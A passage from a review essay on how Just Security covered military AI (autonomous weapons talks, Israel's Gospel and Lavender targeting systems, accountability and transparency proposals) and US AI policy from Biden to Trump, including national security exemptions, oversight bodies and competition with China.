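The obstacle was the CCW's consensus rule. Docherty, who teaches at Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, described its effect in a second article in May 2023, which the clinic also published. Diplomats in Geneva had just negotiated past midnight over their conclusions. One of the few points that remained was that states must not use these weapons if they are "incapable of being used in compliance with IHL" (international humanitarian law), which Docherty observed they could have written before the meeting.

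Her proposed model was the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which governments adopted in Dublin in 2008 after similar talks in the CCW had stalled. Governments that joined those negotiations, known as the Oslo Process, had to accept the goal of a ban at the outset and agreed to finish within two years. The rules allowed votes, and although nobody called one, the possibility prevented any single state from blocking the text. International organizations, campaigners and survivors also took part, whereas Russia had just insisted on removing observers from informal sessions in Geneva. Docherty thought the General Assembly could offer most of the same advantages. A December 2016 article on the site had forecast that supporters of a ban would look outside the CCW.

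Under the cluster munitions treaty, members had destroyed 99 percent of their stockpiles, or 178 million submunitions. Docherty also credits the treaty with influencing nonmembers such as the United States, which had used cluster munitions only once since 2003. But Russia and Ukraine, also nonmembers, were both using them when she wrote. An autonomous weapons treaty would face the same problem, because the United States, Russia, India and Britain all opposed new binding law.

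It would also be harder to enforce through stigma. Investigators can photograph unexploded submunitions in a field and identify the type, but they may not be able to tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person chose the target. Docherty's article makes a good case for leaving a forum where one state can block everything, but it does not address this difference.

Just Security rarely covered the Geneva talks after May 2023. Its *Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW)* tag page lists only a February 2024 podcast between Docherty's article and August 2026. Vestner and Cleobury also summarized the talks in their preview of the Seoul summit.

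### Gospel and Lavender

Most of what the public knows about Israel's targeting software comes from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site. It reported that the Israeli military used a system called Gospel to identify houses and other buildings as targets, and one called Lavender to identify people. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary of the reporting, Lavender scored every Gazan from 1 to 100 on the likelihood of being a militant, and a program called Where's Daddy alerted soldiers when a suspect came home. One source told the magazine they spent 20 seconds on each target and served as a "rubber stamp". The military responded that the magazine had exaggerated the role of these tools and that military analysts had to examine targets independently.

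Rosen wrote Just Security's *Unhuman Killings* in December 2023, four months before the Lavender report, so it deals mainly with Gospel. She argues that AI let Israel find targets in greater numbers and at a faster rate than people could properly check. Israeli commanders had run out of known targets in earlier wars, but now they could go on to attack junior fighters whose deaths made little military difference.

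Much of her evidence comes from the Israeli military. Its former chief, Aviv Kochavi, said that in the 2021 Gaza campaign "this machine" had produced 100 new targets a day, compared with about 50 a year before. In the war that began in October 2023, the military announced that its "target factory" had completed more than 12,000 targets in 27 days, or about 440 a day. It confirmed that Gospel helped produce them quickly. After a little over two months, the military had attacked roughly 25,000 targets, more than four times as many as in previous Gaza wars.

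Rosen also found a flaw in how the military had trained its earlier systems. Analysts had kept no records of the targets they examined and rejected, so the software had plenty of examples of militant activity to learn from but none of things that had looked suspicious and turned out to be innocent. That could plausibly make a system identify too many targets. It is not known whether the military had fixed the problem by 2023.

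The evidence on speed is strong, but the link to civilian deaths is weaker. Rosen cites calculations by the Israeli sociologist Yagil Levy that civilians made up more than 60 percent of the dead in the new war, compared with 30 to 40 percent in earlier campaigns since 2012. The machine Kochavi described was already running during one of those campaigns, the 2021 war, so something besides target-finding software must explain much of the increase. Rosen lists other possible causes, including looser rules on civilian risk, larger bombs, Hamas's practice of hiding among civilians, and the unguided munitions that made up nearly half of those dropped. She claims only that AI "may partially explain" the deaths, and admits that the public cannot check Gospel's accuracy.

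Two days before the war began, the UN Secretary-General had called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Rosen noted that it would probably not apply to Gospel, which is neither fully autonomous nor a weapon. Her point about the law does not depend on the figures above, and it is consistent with the site not tagging her article under autonomous weapons. She suggested using the time AI saves to review targets more carefully, and ended with 12 questions for Israel, including how long its analysts spent on each target, how often the systems were wrong, and whether they used American intelligence.

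Judging by titles, Just Security's catalogue lists no other article from these years about targeting in Gaza, and none defending the systems. The 2015 debate included former military lawyers who thought existing law was sufficient. Similar contributors are largely missing from the Gaza coverage, and readers mostly saw the Israeli position in quotations chosen by a critic.

Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues that Gospel and Lavender could in principle pass the legal review that international law requires for new weapons, and that the main difficulty is how soldiers use them. This fits Rosen's argument, since she was also more concerned about the pace of the strikes than about the code. It suggests that a better review before deployment would not have been enough.

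### Who is responsible for a bad recommendation?

Arthur Holland Michel (2024), in *The Machine Got it Wrong?*, objected to saying that the AI failed when software labels a child holding a stick as an adult with a gun and soldiers then kill the child. He argued that the software processed its data as designed, and that only people can break the law of war because only people can apply it.

This is an odd description of software, because engineers routinely measure how often a system misidentifies things and call the result an error rate. Its legal purpose is to stop an army from treating a child's death as a technical fault for which nobody is accountable.

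Holland Michel, who had written a report on the subject for the ICRC, thought soldiers could judge a recommendation only if they understood three things about it:

- Uncertainties are what the system cannot know. An infrared image has no color, for example, and the training data may have contained no children with sticks.
- Assumptions turn data into a label. A system may treat any aircraft approaching at more than 300 knots as a threat, although airliners fly that fast too.
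- Biases appear when the real world differs from the one the designers had in mind. A system that looks for guns will pick out farmers guarding their livestock.

In his example from Gaza, systems reportedly counted frequent changes of mobile phone number as one sign that somebody was a combatant. But civilians there often change numbers because they have lost their phones or service in the fighting, so the war itself was producing the behavior that made them look suspicious.

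Rosen wanted commanders to slow down, which would help an analyst who has 20 seconds and needs ten minutes. But more time alone would do little for an analyst who does not know that the score depends partly on phone numbers. According to Holland Michel, decades of research have left many questions unanswered about how people can take account of such hidden assumptions.

He insisted that the fault is always human, but he also expected that often no particular person would be held responsible. In his view, an operator who knew nothing of the faulty assumption could not be fully to blame. The designers would probably have legal protection, or the problem would never have shown up in testing, and a court martial of the leaders who chose to use the system was unlikely. Another article had addressed the same difficulty in January 2023, and its title was a question about whether military AI would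 make misconduct in war harder to investigate.

### Proposals for transparency and human judgment

"Rethinking Responsible Use of Military AI: From Principles to Practice" (September 2024), by Rosen and Bridgeman, addresses how to put principles for military AI into practice. The Just Security article is a short introduction to videos of their panels in Seoul. Rosen set out the proposals in the podcast and in Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024).

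She wanted governments to publish their policies on military AI and to declassify, with redactions, their procedures for using it in intelligence work and in decisions to use force. She hoped that the Biden administration's coming memorandum on AI and national security would do some of this. She also wanted governments to review AI systems regularly for compliance with the law, publish case studies of responsible use, and agree on how international law applies to particular uses. She called on the United States to press allies such as Israel to endorse the Political Declaration. Bridgeman argued that transparency also served the interests of armed forces, because it builds trust in a system and trust can speed up its adoption.

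Rosen's work on AI grew out of her work on American drone strikes, the subject of her October 2023 article "AI and the Future of Drone Warfare", and she based her reasoning partly on them. Legal disagreements had sometimes hampered joint operations between the United States and its European partners, and she expected the same with AI. She also concluded from the drone program that policy guidance, rules of engagement and training may restrain soldiers more effectively than binding law.

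Docherty and Wareham had argued nearly the reverse, and Rosen herself had warned in her article on Gaza against letting states set their own policies for military AI. In 2024 she answered that governments could take these steps immediately, without waiting for a consensus that might take years. That is a fair defense of the proposals as a first step, but they depend on voluntary disclosure, which governments with something to hide are the least likely to provide.

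Lena Trabucco, a research fellow at American University's law school, returned to autonomous weapons in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (October 2025). She thinks the debate on "meaningful human control" has focused too much on the operator at the screen, who may be tired, overloaded or too slow to keep up with the machine, and who in some ways has the least control of anyone involved.

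Trabucco looks instead at decisions throughout a weapon's life. Developers choose the training data and design the display. Commanders decide where the weapon may operate, for how long and against what. Operators guide the weapon, watch it and stop it if necessary. She calls these decisions "embedded human judgment" and wants governments to specify who makes each one and when. She also wants lawyers involved from the design stage, because otherwise engineers end up settling legal questions without meaning to. In her view, commanders need to understand a weapon's risks but don't need to write code, just as they don't need to know the physics of a bullet.

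Horowitz and Scharre's 2015 account of human control already included design, testing and training. Trabucco also assigns tasks to particular people, which makes the idea easier to put into a procedure. She writes about weapons, but her approach also suits targeting software. On her account, the failure in Israel to keep records of rejected targets would be a lapse of judgment by whoever built the training data, long before an analyst saw a recommendation. But when many people each make a small decision, each can blame the others. Trabucco writes that no single actor bears all the responsibility, but she does not explain how a court would divide it, so the gap that Holland Michel described remains.

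In February 2026 Just Security previewed the third REAIM summit, in Spain. Vestner and Cleobury expected the United States to play little part in it. That July the site published Noah Tan's "The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update".

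## How did it cover American AI policy under Biden and Trump, 2023 to 2025?

While Biden was president, Just Security's coverage was mostly about oversight, and its main criticism was that the government's AI rules exempted national security agencies. From late 2024 the site focused more on competition with China, chip exports and the Trump administration's industrial policy, though it kept publishing on surveillance.

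### An earlier series on the intelligence agencies

Corin Stone had raised some of these questions in 2021, in a five-part series that began with Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence in the Intelligence Community*. According to her Just Security author page, *Corin R. Stone*, she had been executive director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and was on leave from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. She thought intelligence agencies were adopting AI too slowly. The Senate had just passed a $200 billion technology bill, and she doubted that the agencies could spend their share well.

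Stone blamed the budget rules in particular. An agency had to define what it wanted at the start of a three-year cycle, most of the money expired at the end of each fiscal year, and officials judged contractors against specifications written years earlier. This process works for a satellite, but an AI specification would be obsolete by delivery. She proposed funds that don't expire, contracts that state a goal and leave the method open, and an isolated test environment where agencies could try out software within weeks or months.

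Stone's last article asked the four congressional committees that oversee the agencies to act more like a company's board. They would focus on strategy and risk instead of small details, and meet agency leaders for informal "coffee catch-ups". In return, they would get closed briefings twice a year and an annual spending review, with the power to stop misused funds immediately. Stone is convincing on the budget rules, which she knew firsthand. Her oversight proposal is less convincing, because she acknowledged that a "history of issues" had damaged Congress's trust in the agencies, yet she wanted Congress to loosen its controls while the agencies were still rebuilding that trust.

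### Biden's executive order and the symposium

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It required companies to notify the government when they trained large new models, and assigned tasks to agencies from Agriculture to Veterans Affairs. Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, wrote in Just Security's *Biden’s Executive Order on AI Gives Sweeping Mandate to DHS* that the order could be read mainly as a national security order. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) received perhaps the longest list of tasks, including studying AI's risks to critical infrastructure, reporting on chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and modernizing immigration routes for AI experts. Hendrix doubted that DHS was ready to lead others on safety, partly because one of its apps reportedly used facial recognition that failed for Black users.

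In Just Security's *Experts React* (2023), five contributors mostly welcomed President Biden's executive order on AI. Julie Owono, a member of Meta's Oversight Board, thought it began an era in which regulators would keep pace with technology companies. Paul Barrett of NYU thought the order tried to cover too much, and that deepfakes, fraud and political misinformation should come before speculative threats to humanity. Barrett and Bishop Garrison, of George Mason University's law school, warned that a later president could undo the order, as President Trump did in January 2025.

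Rosen's symposium on AI governance had opened 12 days before the order. Her essay, *Introduction to Symposium Governing Artificial Intelligence*, is about "AI power", by which she means AI's potential to shape people's options and attitudes. She wrote that a few countries and companies controlled the chips and data needed for advanced models and also dominated the debate about how to govern those models.

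Legal scholar Simon Chesterman developed that point in the first article, Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*. He argued that the actors best able to regulate AI had the least interest in doing so, while those with the most interest had the least leverage. His evidence on the power of companies is strong. In 2022, industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. In 2021, the US government gave $1.5 billion to nonmilitary academic research on AI, about what Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory.

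Governments could still regulate AI, but most feared that doing so would drive developers abroad. They also faced a dilemma that David Collingridge had described half a century before: a new technology is easy to control before anyone knows what harm it will do, but hard to control once the harm is clear. Chesterman proposed an international agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would share AI's benefits widely in exchange for a commitment not to turn the technology into a weapon.

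Chesterman acknowledged the weaknesses of this plan. Nuclear weapons are expensive and hard to hide, but AI weapons may be neither, and international organizations give little role to the companies that build the technology. Governments negotiated the nuclear agency while the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still being felt, and AI has produced no comparable shock. This last difference is probably the most serious, because without such a shock states lack the motive to accept inspections. He added that the United States acted decisively on AI only when it saw an arms race, which fits much of the site's coverage after 2024.

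### The national security exemption

The executive order's rules for government use of AI did not cover national security systems. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected to this exemption in *Experts React* and complained that its scope was unclear. The definition a White House official cited includes weapons, military command systems, intelligence work and anything "critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions". The FBI and DHS mix intelligence with ordinary law enforcement, so whether one of their programs is exempt could depend on how they label it.

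Patel and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union wrote three articles on national security exemptions from AI rules. The first, *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*, appeared in Just Security in December 2023, after both took part in a Senate forum where most of the 21 panelists wanted national security agencies to adopt AI quickly. They called the "two-tiered approach" a mistake because many of the exempt systems affect people inside the United States. For example, the Department of Homeland Security used secret algorithms to pick out travelers for extra scrutiny and had a $3.4 million contract for software to score social media accounts for "pro-terrorist" sympathies.

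Patel and Toomey's best evidence is that the government often didn't know whether such tools worked. In 2017 the department's inspector general criticized five social media monitoring pilot programs for not measuring their effectiveness. They also cite six reported false arrests of Black people after facial recognition searches. The arrests came from ordinary policing, so they show the danger of the technology more than the effect of the exemption.

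In the spring of 2024 the White House budget office issued detailed rules for civilian uses of AI. Agencies had to manage the risks of systems that affected people's rights, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision about them, and let them challenge it. A separate memorandum was to cover national security systems. In *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, Patel and Toomey asked that the memorandum define these systems narrowly, require an inventory of them, make officials review key documents for declassification, and improve public reporting. They gave the example of an FBI system that uses AI to score tips from the public but whose published privacy assessment never mentions AI. They answered the objection that secrecy makes disclosure impossible by noting that the government already releases redacted opinions of its secret surveillance court.

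Their third article, *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, proposed an independent overseer. Congress could either enlarge the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs, or create a new body modeled on it. The existing board was far too small for the job. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, only one of them identified as a technologist, and four of its five members worked part-time. Its 2023 budget was $12.3 million, compared with $214.9 million for the DHS inspector general.

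The new body would cover all AI in national security systems, from the decision to deploy a system through its use, and its mandate would explicitly include civil rights. Its members would serve full-time for six years. They would have access to training data, test results and the models themselves, and could subpoena outside contractors through the attorney general. Each agency would have to notify them of existing and planned systems.

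But the overseer could only recommend that an agency stop using a system. Patel and Toomey base their case for the overseer on the old board's record of informing the public, especially about the NSA's collection of Americans' call records, though they admit this record is uneven. The model was also politically vulnerable. The Trump administration targeted the board in 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, so a similar new body would need better protection.

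In her August 2024 Just Security article *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, argued that AI makes classified decisions even harder to scrutinize. Outsiders already cannot see how these decisions are made, and the officials who make them may not understand how the software reached its recommendation. An inspector with full security clearance could therefore read every document and still be unable to explain why the system had picked out a particular person.

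Deeks wanted Congress to pass a law on high-risk national security AI, modeled on the covert action statute, or at least to require regular reports. Executive branch lawyers would help decide whether to use a machine learning system at all. She also looked to American allies, state governments and technology companies, which can bargain with the agencies because they have information or infrastructure the agencies need. They could act without waiting for Congress, but their interests may differ from the public's. A company might object to how an agency uses its software, or it might prefer to keep the contract. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), published in Lawfare, reviews the book that grew out of this argument.

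### The National Security Memorandum

The Biden administration released its national security memorandum on AI on October 24, 2024, with a separate framework of detailed rules. The framework banned some uses of AI and required extra safeguards for "high-impact" ones, but agencies could waive the safeguards if they interfered with critical missions. Ten experts assessed the two documents in Just Security's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*.

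Four of them (Deeks, Patel, Rosen and Toomey) objected to the lack of outside oversight. Rosen thought the intelligence agencies would be "grading" their own homework. Patel and Toomey noted that the ban on targeting people for exercising their constitutional rights applied only if that was the sole reason for targeting them, and agencies can usually find another. Toomey added that people harmed by these systems would get no notice and little chance of redress. Deeks gave the administration more credit, but wanted several agencies to review high-impact operations together and Congress to find out how the rules were working.

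Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, had the opposite worry. He argued that China would ignore American limits, so officials should keep checking that the lists of banned and high-impact uses did not rule out valuable ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the White House's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, took a middle position. He wrote that the memorandum "kind of, maybe" restricted the agencies meaningfully, but found the framework more promising because officials could update it easily.

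None of the ten defended the absence of outside oversight, so they disagreed mostly about which danger to deal with first. Patel also warned that the documents might not survive a change of administration. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes how Trump's memorandum later rolled back Biden-era oversight requirements and placed accountability for AI within the military chain of command.

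### The turn to competition with China

Some comments on Biden's memorandum already dealt with international competition. Keith Dear, a former adviser to the British prime minister, was relieved that the United States had a plan to stay ahead of China, but expected America's allies to become much more dependent on it. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security thought Washington talked too much about norms while China offered developing countries skills and infrastructure. Rosen objected to the language of winning because she thought it would make agreements with China harder to reach.

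Keegan McBride had been writing about an "AI race" on the site since June 2023. His January 2024 article with Kayla Blomquist listed effective regulation and moral legitimacy among the requirements for leadership in AI, according to Just Security's *Governing Artificial Intelligence Symposium* page. His later titles were more combative. He published "Competition, Not Control, is Key to Winning the Global AI Race" with Matthew Mittelsteadt in September 2024, and "The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race" with Dean Ball two days after that November's presidential election. Anyone can download and adapt open-source models, so publishing them can spread a country's technology quickly, but rivals can use them too, and the developer cannot take them back.

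Rosen's "The AI Presidency", from December 2024, examined what Trump's "America First" policy would mean for global AI governance. An early sign came in February 2025, when the United States and Britain refused to join a declaration at the Paris AI summit that 60 other countries, including China and India, supported. Just Security reported the refusal in its podcast on the summit.

That month Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim published "What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition", about the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek. Heim and McBride discussed the company on the podcast the next day. Three weeks later, in "Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race", Claudia Wilson and Emmie Hine opposed such controls as a response to DeepSeek.

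Sam Winter-Levy wrote about the future of Biden's chip export framework the day after Trump took office, and in June he wrote with Alasdair Phillips-Robins about Trump's AI deals in the Gulf. In September Janet Egan rejected a common argument for chip exports in "Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology". Another article, summarized on Just Security's *Emerging technology* page, warned that using export controls as a bargaining chip in trade talks put national security interests at risk. A person can consistently favor controls on chips and oppose them on open models because, as Chesterman had pointed out in the symposium, officials can inspect physical hardware, whereas a published model is a file that people can copy.

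### Trump's AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, which aimed to speed up AI development, build data centers and export American technology. Seven of the year's catalogue entries mention the plan in their titles. Clara Apt and Rosen covered the responses to the White House's request for public comments in March. Joshua Geltzer wrote a preview on July 18 and discussed the finished plan with Rosen, Jenny Marron and Winter-Levy on the podcast on July 24. Winter-Levy's written assessment followed on July 25. Two more articles compared the plan with China's.

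David Rubenstein objected on the grounds of federalism, the division of power between the national government and the states. In May, while Congress was considering a ban on enforcing state AI laws, he published "AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium". He returned to the subject on July 30 with a constitutional analysis of the Action Plan, under which federal agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds.

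Supporters of a single national approach have a reasonable point about cost. Garrison noted in 2023 that, without federal guidance, businesses faced a patchwork of state and local laws, and Pugh reported Republican complaints that Biden's requirements were burdensome and held back innovation. But the case for overriding the states would be stronger with a federal standard. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law, so a moratorium would have removed state protections without replacing them.

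### The AI initiative and the 2025 articles

Just Security launched a formal initiative for this work in January 2025. Bridgeman and Goodman (2025), in *Announcing Just Security's Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies Initiative*, promised "rigorous analysis" of what new technology means for security, democracy, foreign policy and rights, and more dialogue between technologists and policymakers. They named Rosen as its first director. She had joined the site in 2021 and had advised the American and British governments on AI governance. Its first project was a speaker series with Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Speakers have included David Koh, Singapore's cybersecurity chief. The announcement lists no other staff and no funder.

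Rosen wrote, hosted or appeared in seven of the 38 entries for 2025 in Just Security's AI catalogue. Sorted by title, the 38 divide as follows:

| Subject | Entries in 2025 |
|---|---|
| China, chips and open models | 13 |
| Federal AI strategy and federalism | 9 |
| Government use of AI and surveillance | 7 |
| International governance | 4 |
| Autonomous weapons | 1 |
| Other | 4 |

Some items could go in more than one group, but the trend is clear. Counted the same way, the first group has one entry in 2023 and four in 2024. The seven articles on government use continue both older arguments. Rachel Bombach wrote about AI's potential in intelligence analysis, Stone's earlier subject. Patel argued that the government's AI-driven "Catch and Revoke" program threatened First Amendment rights.

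Just Security's coverage of military AI use and domestic AI policy overlapped in March 2026, when Bridgeman criticized Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for labeling the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a dispute over its Pentagon contract, according to the site's *AI & Emerging Technology* page.
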